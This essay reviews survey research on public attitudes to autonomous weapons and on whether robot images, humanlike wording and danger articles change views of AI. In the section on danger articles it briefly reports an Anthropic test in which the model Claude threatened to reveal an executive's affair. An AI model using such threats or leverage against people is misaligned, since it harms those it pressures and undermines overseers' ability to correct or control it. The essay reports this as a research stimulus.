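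Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, has wondered whether people would fear them at all if James Cameron had never made the Terminator films, according to a review of his book from ICDS (2018), an Estonian defence research centre. No experiment on a label or on question order can answer that, because every participant grew up in a world with those films. Young and Carpenter's claim that fiction has no effect on most people is therefore too strong, since they showed only that a brief reminder of it has no large effect. They also call the public's fears legitimate, which is a judgement about the weapons. Someone who thinks autonomous weapons would save civilian lives could accept all their data and still disagree.

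### Support without the label

Later polls that did not mention killer robots found high opposition to the weapons and high support for a treaty. Ipsos ran two of them, the second commissioned by the campaign, and Human Rights Watch published the results. In 2017, 56% of respondents in 23 countries opposed using "lethal autonomous weapons systems" in war. In December 2018, 61% of respondents in 26 countries opposed it. The three added countries did not cause the rise, since their average was also about 61%. But opposition rose by 24 points in China and 21 in Turkey in less than two years, increases so large that differences between the samples may have contributed.

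In the United States, Carpenter found that 55% opposed the weapons in 2013. Opposition was 45% in 2017 and 52% in 2018. The questions differed, so these figures aren't proof that opposition held steady, but nothing in them suggests that five years of campaigning against "killer robots" had increased it.

The most direct recent figure on support for a treaty comes from the Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which surveyed 1,202 American adults in July and August 2025. After receiving a briefing and the best arguments on each side, 74% wanted their government to work for an international treaty banning weapons that use AI to fire on targets autonomously, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it. Support was 75% among Republicans and 77% among Democrats.

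| Survey | What the question called the weapon | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carpenter, US, 2013 | "fully autonomous weapons" or "killer robots" | 53% for a treaty campaign, 19% against |
| Ipsos, 26 countries, 2018 | "lethal autonomous weapons systems" | 61% against use in war, 22% for |
| Program for Public Consultation, US, 2025 | weapons that use AI to fire autonomously | 74% for working towards a treaty ban |

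Support for a treaty in the United States seems to have risen from 53% in 2013 to 74% in 2025, but most or all of that rise may be an effect of the survey method. In 2013, 28% of people were unsure about the campaign, and about 74% of those with an opinion supported it. A survey that briefs its respondents presumably leaves fewer of them unsure. *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons* (2016) argues that a bare question captures the instinctive reaction of people who know little, while an experiment that includes the arguments of politicians and experts comes closer to showing how a real debate would affect them.

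The 2025 survey also suggests that a measure can be popular without evoking a frightening image. Just as many people, 74%, wanted AI companies to tell the government how they had trained programs that make decisions about matters such as healthcare and loans, and 80% wanted labels on deepfakes. If Americans favour most of the AI rules that pollsters describe to them, images like the Terminator aren't needed to explain their support for this one.

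### The talks in Geneva

On 21 November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, governments agreed in Geneva to develop rules on autonomous weapons within two years, but left open whether the rules will be legally binding. Farge (2026), in *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028*, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel were among those opposed. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose 128 members decide by consensus, so a single government can block an agreement. Some observers want to restart the talks outside the Convention, which is how campaigners against landmines and cluster munitions got their treaties.

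A lack of public support does not seem to be holding up a treaty. Three quarters of Americans told pollsters that their government should work for a ban, but it helped to prevent a commitment to binding rules. In Russia, 59% opposed the weapons in the 2018 Ipsos poll. Even if the campaign's name did win over another five per cent of the public, that probably didn't change any votes in Geneva.

The name may be more useful for getting attention. Farge's headline for Reuters contains it, as do the headlines of the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026) and AFP's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). All three large news agencies were covering a week of procedural argument about a weapons convention, which it would otherwise have been difficult to interest an editor in. Journalists used the phrase before the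 campaign did, so the campaign can't take all the credit. Attention also doesn't guarantee agreement, and critics who think the phrase silly can point to the same headlines.

### Whether real wars now supply the picture

In 2013 the weapons in Carpenter's question were still under development. By 2026 military AI was in the news. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) mentions autonomous drones and ground robots in Ukraine, reports that the United States used AI to select targets for air strikes on Iran, and a public quarrel between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over military use of Anthropic's systems. Weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves are still uncommon. According to ABC News, activists say armed drones have done so in a few instances, but no army has introduced them widely.

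Carpenter's question opened with drones, and the 2018 Ipsos question distinguished autonomous weapons from "current day 'drones'". Both questions offered drones as an anchor, so even in 2013 respondents had a real weapon to think of as well as a fictional one.

The recent polls can't show whether wars have since replaced the films in people's minds. Ipsos asked opponents in 2018 what concerned them most, and 66% agreed that the weapons would "cross a moral line because machines should not be allowed to kill". So many people would not have chosen the same words on their own. Jungherr and colleagues asked for ratings. To find out what people picture, researchers would have to ask for the first words that "autonomous weapon" brings to mind, or repeat Carpenter's open question and count how many answers mention drones and how many mention the Terminator.

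Jungherr and colleagues provide indirect evidence on how much the killer-robot image affects opinion. In January 2026 they asked 9,000 people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, from reading satellite images to an "AI-controlled defense system" that destroys enemy units without human intervention. People in every country rated the last use least appropriate, but its average rating fell below 4, the middle of the seven-point scale, only in the United Kingdom. The survey described a defensive system on a battlefield and didn't mention civilians, and a person could find such a system fairly appropriate and still want a treaty.

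The survey also measured how much people agreed with statements such as "machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control", which the researchers call principled opposition. This opposition predicted lower ratings for the fully autonomous weapon but was unrelated to the average rating of all six uses. People's general view of whether AI benefits society predicted both ratings much more strongly. Jungherr and colleagues infer that experience with everyday AI may matter more to opinion on military AI than fear of killer robots does.

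The researchers also found that people who saw greater risks in AI, including a threat to humanity's existence, rated the fully autonomous weapon as slightly more appropriate than others did. They suggest that some respondents consider AI dangerous and powerful, expect rival countries to arm themselves with it, and want their own to keep up. Another explanation may be that some people give high ratings to everything in a questionnaire. Either way, the survey doesn't support the idea that fear of AI in general leads people to oppose autonomous weapons.

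Images from real wars could affect support for a ban differently from images of the Terminator. The Terminator fights for no country, but a drone over Ukraine belongs to one side, and a viewer who wants that side to win may not want its drones banned. In Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland, people who distrusted Russia more were slightly more favourable to military AI. Images of Ukrainian drones holding off an invader could explain this, but fear of Russia alone could explain it equally well.

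Software that picks targets resembles a killer robot even less. A person looks at its suggestions and gives the order, at least formally, so it is not an autonomous weapon and a ban on such weapons would not cover it. News stories about it resemble those that Crépel and Cardon placed in the world of algorithms, with a company that made the product, an official who bought it and victims whom reporters can name. Readers who get their idea of military AI from such stories might reasonably want testing, disclosure or someone to prosecute, and see a treaty on killer robots as addressing a different problem.

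For the same reason, Carpenter's result from 2013 may no longer hold. Both halves of that sample may have pictured the Terminator, whether they read "fully autonomous weapon" or "killer robots". If most Americans now picture a small drone when they read the first term, those who read the second would picture something different. The label could then raise support for a ban, or lower it by making a weapon that people have seen on the news sound like something from a film.

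## When people accept autonomous weapons

Some people class autonomous weapons with equipment armies already own, such as missiles, tanks and remote-controlled drones. They judge a new weapon by whether it works and keeps soldiers alive. Opponents in Carpenter's 2013 survey instead compared autonomous weapons to soldiers and objected that the weapons had no conscience.

Supporters in that survey mostly wanted to protect American troops, and according to Good Authority, few also expressed concern for foreign civilians. Almost nobody suggested that machines might commit fewer war crimes than soldiers, although some experts defend the weapons for that reason.

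Jungherr and colleagues designed their nine-country survey to find out which familiar thing people have in mind when they judge military AI: AI in general, machines that make life-and-death decisions, or military power. They measured attitudes to military power by asking how far people agreed with statements such as that their country needs a strong military to achieve anything in international politics. Each extra point of agreement on the seven-point scale went with a rating of military AI that was 0.17 points higher, other things being equal. Belief in the benefits of AI had a stronger link, at 0.45 points.

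The category in which people place autonomous weapons could matter a good deal. Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026), in *Too brutal for war*, asked 1,046 American adults to judge military strikes that varied at random in weapon type, effectiveness and expected civilian deaths. Civilian deaths mattered most, but when everything else was equal, people also clearly ranked the weapons, from most to least preferred: cyberattacks, conventional weapons, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often preferred a strike with a weapon they liked to a more effective or less deadly strike with one they disliked. The study didn't include autonomous weapons, so it is unclear whether Americans would rank them near conventional weapons or near chemical weapons.

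### Horowitz's scenarios

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought that Carpenter had measured opinion without the arguments people would hear in a real debate. His *Public opinion and the politics of the killer robots debate* (2016) compared a plain question like Carpenter's with versions that gave reasons to want the weapons. Some respondents read that autonomous weapons would protect American troops. Some read that the weapons were more effective than the alternatives, and others that they were not. Support was significantly higher when the weapons seemed more necessary.

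The participants were a convenience sample of Americans. Asked the plain question, 48% opposed the weapons, 38% supported them and 15% were unsure. Horowitz considers this a partial replication of Carpenter's result, and more people did oppose the weapons than support them. But support was 12 points higher than in Carpenter's representative sample, so the baseline figures may not describe Americans in general.

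Carpenter reports that 50% still opposed the weapons after reading that they were both necessary and effective. If that figure leaves out people who were unsure, the matching baseline would be about 56%, and opposition fell by about six points. Otherwise, opposition didn't fall. Horowitz later made a stronger claim in a lecture, according to The Colgate Maroon-News' *Public Attitude Toward Autonomous Weapons Systems*, saying that moral qualms "go away" when people hear that adversaries are already developing the technology. That is hard to reconcile with half the sample remaining opposed, even if the lecture was about a different scenario.

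The dispute had a legal side because the Martens Clause, which dates from the Hague Convention of 1899, refers states to the "dictates of the public conscience" where no treaty covers a practice. Human Rights Watch had argued that killer robots would offend that conscience, and Carpenter ran the 2013 survey partly to check that claim. Horowitz concluded that it was too early to say that public opposition put the weapons in breach of the clause.

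Diplomats heard about this research before the article came out. CNAS's *Presentation on Public Opinion and Security Issues of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015) records that Horowitz, also a fellow at that Washington think tank, spoke at the UN talks in April 2015. Peter Asaro replied for the committee on robot arms control that Sharkey had helped to form. In *ICRAC second statement on Overarching Issues, 2015 CCW Expert Meeting* (2015), he agreed with Horowitz that public opinion and public conscience are different.

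### Carpenter's objections

Carpenter responded to the article in a post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva. Carpenter argued that leading questions can produce almost any answer, so the best guide to what people think is what they say when nobody has primed them, with reasons given in their own words. Horowitz's scenarios also mentioned only possible advantages, and none of the dangers that had worried Carpenter's respondents, such as civilian deaths or a greater likelihood of war.

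Carpenter also thought that the scenarios measured the wrong thing. A conscience is supposed to restrain people when breaking a rule would be useful, so it proves little that some people accept breaking one when a researcher tells them to assume it is useful. Carpenter compared this to torture. Some Americans accept torture in a scenario where it is certain to work, but most opposed it throughout George W. Bush's presidency, even in surveys with such scenarios.

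Horowitz replied that the article had never claimed to measure the public conscience. Most people know little about autonomous weapons and form opinions from what politicians, officers and campaigners tell them, so an answer given without any context may hardly count as an opinion. Carpenter's plain question had a context too. A pacifist who answers it may be objecting to weapons in general, with no particular view about autonomy. Open answers also don't always reveal the real reason, because people often find it hard to put moral feelings into words.

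Horowitz admitted leaving out a scenario in which the weapons were worse than the alternatives. Carpenter had already shown that most people opposed the weapons, so it was more informative to test whether good news about them could reduce that opposition. If it couldn't, the opposition would have been unusually firm. The longer version of the reply, *Building Social Science Knowledge on Public Attitudes and Autonomous Weapons*, also questions Carpenter's distinction between conscience and usefulness. Someone may want to spare civilians because killing them is wrong or because it makes a war look illegitimate, and weighing consequences is also a way to reason about right and wrong.

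Horowitz seems right that no question is neutral. Even in Carpenter's survey, respondents repeated the phrase "in the loop" from the question. But a one-sided set of scenarios can only show how far opinion moves in one direction, and in a real debate the other side would answer. Carpenter cites Sarah Kreps, who found that polls inflated Americans' support for drone strikes because the questions were worded as if the strikes were legal and effective.

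Adding civilian deaths to a scenario doesn't always make people recoil, however. A reader of Carpenter's post pointed to an experiment on nuclear weapons by Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino. In one version, 39% of participants preferred a nuclear strike that was twice as likely as a conventional one to destroy the target but would kill 25,000 civilians instead of 100.

### A choice between two drones

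In *Algorithmic Aversion?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka (2023) describe an experiment centered on the danger to civilians. In June 2022 they recruited 999 American adults through Prolific, an online survey platform. Participants imagined that their country had joined a UN-mandated force fighting the Boko Haram insurgency in Nigeria. The force had learned of a suspected training camp in a village, and its commander had to choose between striking with a remote-controlled drone, whose human pilot would decide which target to hit, and an autonomous drone, whose computer program would decide without further human input once someone had activated it.

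Everyone read that either drone would keep UN troops out of danger but might mistake civilians for insurgents. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of five versions. One gave no figures for that risk, and the others cited data from previous operations. Participants then said which drone they wanted the commander to use. The researchers report most of the results as odds ratios, which compare two groups at a time. Combined with the group sizes, these give the share of each group that preferred the autonomous drone.

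| What people read about the risk of hitting civilians | People | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|---|
| No figures | 216 | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | 202 | 14% |
| Equal, and officers would answer for unlawful deaths | 189 | 16% |
| Somewhat higher for the remote-controlled drone | 188 | 62% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | 204 | 67% |

A modest advantage in accuracy raised the preference for the autonomous drone from 14% to 62%. Few survey experiments find effects that large, and Carpenter's change of label from "autonomous weapons" to "killer robots" had no detectable effect. A bigger advantage in accuracy added only five more percentage points, which could be due to chance. The rise from 7% to 14% is also uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers excluded people who misremembered the figures, or when they weighted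 the sample to resemble the population.

Few people chose the autonomous drone when they had no figures, partly because they assumed it was more likely to misidentify its target. The researchers gave the same scenario to 300 other Americans and asked them to estimate the risk of misidentification. Their estimates averaged about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. A difference of 20 percentage points between someone's two estimates roughly doubled the odds of choosing the drone they thought safer. Still, people who thought the two drones equally risky tended to prefer the remote-controlled one.

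The low baseline also affects how we might read Horowitz's result. Both drones in the Nigerian scenario keep soldiers safe, and hardly anyone picked the autonomous one. When Horowitz's respondents became more supportive of weapons that protect American troops, they may have approved of machines that replace soldiers at the front, which a drone piloted from another country can do just as well.

In the group given no figures, most people who chose the human pilot gave accidents as their reason. Some doubted that a program could tell a villager from an insurgent, and others distrusted the technology in general. Carpenter's respondents had written more about humanity and conscience. The scenario probably explains some of the difference, since everyone had just read that the drones might mistake civilians for insurgents. Carpenter's warning about priming applies here even to the control group.

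Concern about who would be held responsible had almost no influence on which drone people chose. Naming officers who would answer for unlawful deaths made no detectable difference, and only 8 of the 216 people who were given no figures brought up responsibility themselves. Yet in another survey, the same researchers found that 57% of 1,037 Americans thought it would be harder to hold someone legally accountable for deaths that an autonomous drone caused.

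Other research casts some doubt on how much people distrust the machine's accuracy. In *The political viability of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) ran three experiments on a representative American sample and varied how much the machine did by itself. People thought the system about as reliable when it had more autonomy, but they blamed the drone operator less when a mistake killed civilians. The 300 people who gave estimates had judged both drones side by side, which may have led them to draw a contrast they might not draw when considering one system alone.

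### The same test in four countries

A study of Americans reading about Boko Haram is a narrow basis for claims about the public, partly because people may accept methods against terrorists that they would reject against a foreign army. For *Mind over Metal* (Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues, 2026), the three researchers and Anja Dahlmann tested this in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China. As before, they varied the information about the risk of hitting the wrong target. They also varied whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. They registered their plan before collecting data, which makes it harder to pick out a chance result afterwards.

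The Peace Research Center Prague, where several of the researchers work, reports that people in all four countries responded to the risk information in similar ways. The enemy's identity had no significant effect. The earlier American result therefore doesn't seem to depend on an American audience or a terrorist target. It could still depend on a scenario in which a commander has already decided to attack.

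Chinese respondents were more supportive of the weapons than those in the other three countries. Jungherr and colleagues also found comparatively high support for military AI in China in January 2026. The results of the 2018 Ipsos poll, which had no scenario, were less clear. More people supported the weapons in China than in the United States (32% against 24%), but more also opposed them (60% against 52%), because fewer Chinese respondents were undecided. Brazilians were more favourable than either, with 36% for and 46% against. Opinion may have changed since then, or people may answer differently when given a concrete military scenario.

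People in different countries responded similarly to risk despite these differences in overall support. People in a country that is more willing to use autonomous weapons can still care as much as people elsewhere about whether the weapons hit the right target.

### How much of the opposition is fixed

Among people who read that the drones were equally accurate, 86% chose the human pilot, whereas about half should have if they cared only about accuracy. Most Americans therefore seem to prefer a human decision for reasons other than accuracy, unless many of them disbelieved the figures. The share choosing the human pilot was 38% when the autonomous drone was somewhat more accurate and 33% when it was much more accurate. Since the groups were random, roughly half the sample would apparently prefer a human to decide but would give that up to reduce the danger to civilians, while about a third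 would not.

That third is an upper limit on how many people have a fixed moral objection, because it also includes people who doubted the figures, skimmed the text or expected a program to fail in some new way. The scenarios never explicitly described the autonomous drone as less accurate, so Carpenter's complaint about one-sided conditions partly applies here too. But only 7% chose the autonomous drone when they had no figures, so describing it as less accurate could not have lowered support much further.

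A month later, Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka looked for a fixed objection more directly. They surveyed 836 of the participants again to measure their concern for human dignity, partly by asking about an imaginary machine that would execute prisoners. People who were more concerned about dignity were less likely to have chosen the autonomous drone, but the link was no longer significant among those who had read that the drone was more accurate. In the survey of 1,037 people, 41% thought it less ethical for a program to kill someone than for a pilot to do it, yet 71% saw no difference in dignity. Philosophers and campaigners often base the moral case against these weapons on dignity, but ordinary people seem to object to a machine's decision without thinking of it in terms of dignity.

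*Morally opposed?* (Horowitz and Maxey, 2026) offers a better way to sort these attitudes, by whether a person holds a view with moral conviction and, separately, whether the view concerns the weapon's inherent nature or its results. Someone who thinks that a machine should never decide to kill has a moral objection that better software wouldn't remove. Someone who thinks it wrong to endanger civilians may oppose an inaccurate weapon with equal conviction, then demand its use once it is more accurate than a pilot. The 2020 version of the paper calls the first reaction "moral instinct" and the second "moral outcome". Its other two types are people who judge the weapon by its operational results and people who are sceptical of the technology.

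Researchers concluded from two large American surveys that moral conviction about autonomous weapons is common, but that opponents have mixed reasons and some attitudes depend on results, especially the protection of civilians. This undercuts an assumption encouraged by Carpenter and Horowitz's argument, that an opinion which changes with the facts must be practical rather than moral. Many of the people who switched to the autonomous drone may have done so for moral reasons.

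### Approving a strike and supporting a treaty

These findings don't show that two thirds of Americans would accept autonomous weapons if they worked well. Participants in the drone experiment could at first answer that they wanted neither drone, but the researchers then made them choose one. The 62% could therefore include people who opposed the whole operation but picked the drone less likely to kill villagers. Those people might also want a treaty banning both kinds of drone.

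*AI on the Battlefield?*, a study of 2,500 Americans, measured support for developing autonomous weapons separately from support for global cooperation to limit AI on the battlefield. News that rivals or allies were already developing the weapons raised support for developing them but did not change support for cooperation. Security fears may therefore increase support for the weapons without turning people against a treaty.

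Most Americans chose the more accurate autonomous drone in 2022, and most favoured working for a treaty ban in 2025. These positions are consistent. A treaty would bind the rival as well, so someone can prefer that nobody have the weapons and still not want their own country to be the only one without them. Opinion on nuclear weapons is similar. Publics that accept nuclear strikes in some experiments also support abolishing nuclear weapons and want their governments to ratify the treaty that bans them.

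Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka go further, arguing that if autonomous weapons become better than humans at telling civilians from fighters, the public will support them, and a ban may therefore not last. They still see value in regulation, because the technology may never get that good and some opposition doesn't depend on accuracy. They advise campaigners to combine the argument about accidents with the claim that automated killing is wrong in itself.

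Their warning is reasonable for a campaign that relies entirely on accidents. But a choice between two drones is weak evidence about whether people would want to leave an existing treaty, especially if leaving meant that rivals could deploy the weapons too. The experiment also gave participants accuracy figures that nobody disputed. In a real debate, many such figures would come from the armies that wanted the weapons, and voters would have to decide whether to believe them.

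## Frightening pictures, humanlike words and articles about danger

Critics of the phrase "killer robots" objected to a label for one kind of weapon. Other researchers and campaigners similarly argue that pictures of humanlike robots, and anthropomorphic language such as "thinks" or "decides", give people a false idea of AI as a whole and lead to bad policy. Survey experiments have tested pictures, wording and whole articles, with quite different results.

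### The case against the robot

Between May 2017 and May 2018, the Royal Society and a Cambridge research centre held four workshops on the stories people tell about AI, with more than 150 scientists, scholars, journalists, officials and others. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter* (2018), which came out of the workshops, argues that most people know little about how AI works and so rely on stories, the popular ones being about humanlike machines and extreme futures. On this account, people then worry about robots taking jobs one by one and overlook biased software or lost privacy. Politicians respond to these worries, or absorb the same stories, and may stifle useful research or write unnecessary rules.

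Exaggerated hopes can also do harm by persuading governments to leave an industry alone. The Royal Society did not treat all fear as a mistake, because some participants thought fear of nuclear power had helped engineers take safety seriously.

In *Better Images of AI*, Dihal and Duarte (2023) advise editors and designers to use fewer white robots, glowing brains and robot hands reaching out as in Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*. They argue that showing a robot that seems to act alone hides the people who built the system, and that androids with guns spread fear of AI in general and mislead people about what autonomous weapons look like. They also warn that the colour blue "nudges people towards acceptance and resignation".

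Their advice came from roundtables and workshops with over 100 experts. These experts know which pictures editors use and why they themselves dislike them, but they can't tell from this how the pictures affect readers.

An editor can drop a picture because it is inaccurate, without needing an experiment to justify the decision. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, the Oxford researcher Maggie Mustaklem points out that nobody would put a photo of a pear on an article about apples, yet editors put robots on articles about language models. But AI changes, and a picture that exaggerated in 2023 may exaggerate less now. Dihal and Duarte objected to pictures of brains partly because AI systems were "highly specialised", which describes today's general-purpose models poorly.

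### Siri, friendly robots and Skynet

In *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues (2021) tested whether pictures change opinion. They surveyed a representative sample of 1,936 American adults in March 2020, more than two and a half years before ChatGPT came out. Each person read a definition of AI, followed at random by a hopeful sentence, a warning, both, or neither. The hopeful sentence suggested that AI could make people safer and solve many of the world's problems. The warning mentioned dangers, disrupted lives and the possible end of humanity.

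The researchers also randomly assigned the pictures. One group saw an Amazon smart speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri. Another saw two real household robots with humanlike but unthreatening bodies. A third saw film villains: a Terminator, the logo of Skynet (the system that tries to wipe out humanity in the *Terminator* films) and Ultron, a murderous robot from the *Avengers* series. The rest saw no picture. Everyone then said how much they supported developing AI, spending public money on AI research, and banning AI.

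Support averaged 2.50 on a scale from 0 to 4 among people who read neither sentence. It was 2.59 after the hopeful sentence, 2.41 after the warning and 2.55 after both. Only the gap between the hopeful sentence and the warning was statistically significant. The pictures made no significant difference by themselves, whether they showed a speaker, a friendly robot or a Terminator.

Pictures did seem to matter in combination with text. Support was highest, at 2.70, among people who saw Siri and the smart speaker with the hopeful sentence, and lowest, at 2.22, among those who saw the film villains with the warning. Both the sentence and the picture differ between these groups, so the gap of half a point overstates what the picture did. A fairer comparison uses only people who read the warning. They averaged 2.41 across four picture groups of similar size, so the three groups that did not see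 the villains must have averaged about:

(4 × 2.41 − 2.22) ÷ 3 = 2.47

The villain pictures were therefore associated with about a quarter of a point less support among people who had just read a warning. This is the study's best evidence for the campaigners' claim, but it comes from one of sixteen combinations, with roughly 120 people in each. The researchers had not predicted whether text and pictures would interact, and they found that the combined effect also varied with age and gender. The result needs to be replicated before an editor relies on it.

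Bingaman and colleagues suggest that people may not have known what to make of the pictures until they read an accompanying sentence. Ratings in Naneva's *Attitudes toward robots* (2021) cast some doubt on this. The 159 participants, mostly student volunteers at the University of Sheffield, rated pictures of robots from 1 (safe) to 7 (threatening). The Terminator and Ultron both scored above 6, although participants found them only moderately familiar. Pepper, a friendly-looking real robot, scored 2.2. People can evidently see that the Terminator is menacing without a caption. Perhaps Americans saw this too, but thought a film villain irrelevant to research funding until they read the warning about the end of humanity.

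The study can't show whether any picture changed support for a ban, because the researchers averaged the answers on development, funding and banning into one score and published no separate results. People tended to answer the three questions consistently, but someone could want less public money for AI without wanting to outlaw it. A later paper by other researchers reports support for development alone, which was 58% among people who read neither sentence, 59% among those who read the hopeful one and 55% among those who read the warning. It doesn't break these figures down by picture.

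The definition of AI that participants read may also have weakened the test. It described thought processes "similar to humans" and mentioned computers "being able to think for themselves". Even the people who saw no picture had therefore just read that AI resembles a human mind, so a picture of a humanlike robot could add less to that impression.

These results may not hold today. In 2020 a voice assistant was the most advanced AI that many Americans had used. Since then many have talked to a chatbot, and they may pay less attention to pictures because they can rely on their own experience. They may also find Skynet less far-fetched now.

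Naneva found some effects on attitudes to robots, which are distinct from views on policy. People watched the same video of three robots, but some read that the robots were real and others that they were fictional. Those who believed the robots were real viewed them, and robots in general, more favourably. In a second experiment, 56 people ranked either five film robots or five real ones for jobs such as cleaning a house. The two groups' attitudes differed only after Naneva adjusted for how good or evil the robots seemed, when people who had seen real robots associated robots with pleasant words slightly more readily. Naneva had left out the Terminator and Ultron because no real robot was frightening enough to match them, so this experiment did not test the effects of fear.

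### The same articles in two wordings

Some critics want writers to change their verbs as well as their pictures. An essay in The Conversation (2026) advises them not to make AI the subject of a sentence when it is a tool, and to prefer words like "process" and "compute" to "imagine" and "create". *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, by Betty Li Hou and three colleagues, reports an experiment that followed almost the same rules.

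Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited 900 Americans with no training in computer science. Most read seven or eight pages of neutral explanatory articles about either large language models (the programs behind chatbots) or recommendation systems such as Netflix's. Half of these participants read a version that described AI in humanlike terms, and half read a plain version. The humanlike version said that nobody understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version referred to "the mechanisms behind them". The plain version also described people using AI to "produce" content instead of AI "crafting" it.

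The researchers tried to keep the meaning the same but didn't always succeed. One humanlike passage describes a team working out how to stop a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, "from going rogue". In the plain version, the team wants "predictable and reliable outcomes" from very advanced models. The humanlike version's meaning was therefore somewhat more alarming as well, which should have made a difference easier to find.

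Participants answered questions before and after reading, and the researchers kept the 815 who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right. The 13 outcomes covered who is responsible when AI causes harm, whether humans might lose control of it, whether it will replace doctors and teachers, how much safety testing can achieve, and whether AI is good for society.

Hou and colleagues compared the versions using Bayes factors, which measure how much more likely the results would be if the wording had no effect than if it had an effect of a plausible size, or the reverse. They treated factors below 3 as inconclusive. With both technologies combined, the results for 12 of the 13 outcomes favoured no effect, by factors of about 4 to 9. The result for the other outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive.

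The table gives the average change on three five-point scales. It includes a separate group of 97 people who read articles about the dangers of AI.

| Outcome | Humanlike wording | Plain wording | Articles about danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans may lose control of AI | −0.52 | −0.55 | −0.14 |
| Confidence in safety testing | +0.17 | +0.20 | −0.32 |
| How positive AI's effect on society is | +0.12 | +0.09 | −0.40 |

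The two wordings differ by about 0.03 of a point on each outcome. But a Bayes factor depends on the effect size the researchers consider plausible, and they chose an eighth of the scale's width, or half a point here. When they repeated the analysis with half that size, the number of outcomes with clear evidence of no effect fell from seven to two for language models and from ten to three for recommendation systems. The experiment is therefore good evidence against a large effect of humanlike wording, but much weaker evidence against a small one. Judging from the published significance tests, humanlike wording could have raised worry about losing control by up to about 0.15 of a point or lowered it by nearly 0.1.

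The plain articles could also have only a limited effect, because they still used the terms "artificial intelligence", "machine learning" and "neural network". In addition, 89% of the participants had already used a chatbot, and reading a few pages without the word "think" may not undo the impression left by a program that answers in the first person.

An earlier experiment, reported in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), also found little effect. In it, 954 people read about two invented AI products, described in either humanlike or plain terms. The humanlike descriptions did not make them trust the products more overall, and the type of product seemed to matter more than the wording.

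Humanlike presentation can change some beliefs, though. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Dharmasiri and colleagues, 2025), 470 people watched either no video or a short one that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Those who saw the companion video believed more strongly that language models have mental capacities, such as having intentions or remembering things.

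This is consistent with the result on wording. A video about companions makes a claim about what a language model is, while the two sets of articles made much the same claims in different words. The experiments also measured different things, and someone could come to believe that a chatbot has intentions without changing their opinion of safety testing. If so, critics would be right that humanlike presentation affects how people understand AI, but they would still have to show that it affects policy.

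### Articles about danger

Hou and colleagues included the articles about danger to check that a single reading could change anyone's mind. The articles were excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic risks, a *New York Times* story about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and an Anthropic report on simulated tests in which its model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair.

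After reading, people were more negative about AI's effect on society (Bayes factor about 147,000) and less confident that testing could make it safe (Bayes factor about 37). Their views on whether users or developers are responsible for harm, and their overall expectations about AI replacing human work, changed little or not at all. The result on losing control was inconclusive.

The researchers compared this group only with its own earlier answers, but they asked different questions about control the second time. Before reading, people said whether AI can influence opinions, whether humans may rely on it too much, and whether it may become harder to override. Afterwards, they said whether nobody may fully understand AI's actions, whether humans may be unable to control its harms, and whether they may no longer be able to turn it off. The later statements are more extreme, so agreement could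 fall without anyone becoming less worried.

Agreement fell in all five groups, but it fell least among people who read about danger, by 0.14 compared with an average of about 0.54 in the other four. Since the researchers assigned the articles at random, the difference of 0.4 suggests that reading about danger made people more worried about losing control than they would otherwise have been. The difference varies by comparison group. It is about 0.2 against people who read about language models and 0.6 against people who read about Netflix-style recommendations.

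The same comparison strengthens the other two results. Confidence in testing and views of AI's effect on society both rose slightly in the other four groups, so readers of the danger articles ended up about half a point lower than the others on each. The questions about testing also changed between the two surveys, but harder questions can't explain a fall in only one group.

Content and wording are hard to separate in stories like these, so it would be hasty to conclude that only content matters. The researchers left the danger articles unedited, so they were full of humanlike language. Blackmail also requires someone who wants something and makes a threat. An editor could write that people used a model to output a threatening message, but that would misdescribe a test in which nobody had asked for one. The plot, as well as the verbs, gave readers a concrete picture of AI as a schemer, which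 is a form of objectification.

The articles about danger may also have changed how people wrote about AI. Each participant described a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, and those who had read about danger used more humanlike phrases the second time. Hou and colleagues call this strong evidence but report a Bayes factor of 2.671, which is inconclusive by their own standard, so there may be a misprint. If the finding is right, alarming news can lead people to use humanlike language, and humanlike language may also make people more alarmed.

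People can lose confidence in safety testing without favoring any particular policy. One reader might want stricter tests, another might think testing is pointless and want a halt, and a third might simply expect things to go badly. The experiment did not measure any of these views.

### News of benefits and news of risks

In another experiment, one closer to policy, American researchers surveyed 3,165 people in May 2024, with a sample that matched the census on age, gender, education, region and race. Everyone read a one-sentence definition of AI. Some then read a mock news article of about 400 words on either its benefits or its risks. The benefits article promised more accurate diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets through facial recognition, and lessons tailored to each child. The risks article covered the same topics but warned of serious errors, surveillance, harm by unfeeling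 robots, and students who never learn to write.

The table shows how each group's answers differed from those of people who read only the definition, on scales from 1 to 7.

| Question | After the benefits article | After the risks article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do you support developing AI further? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
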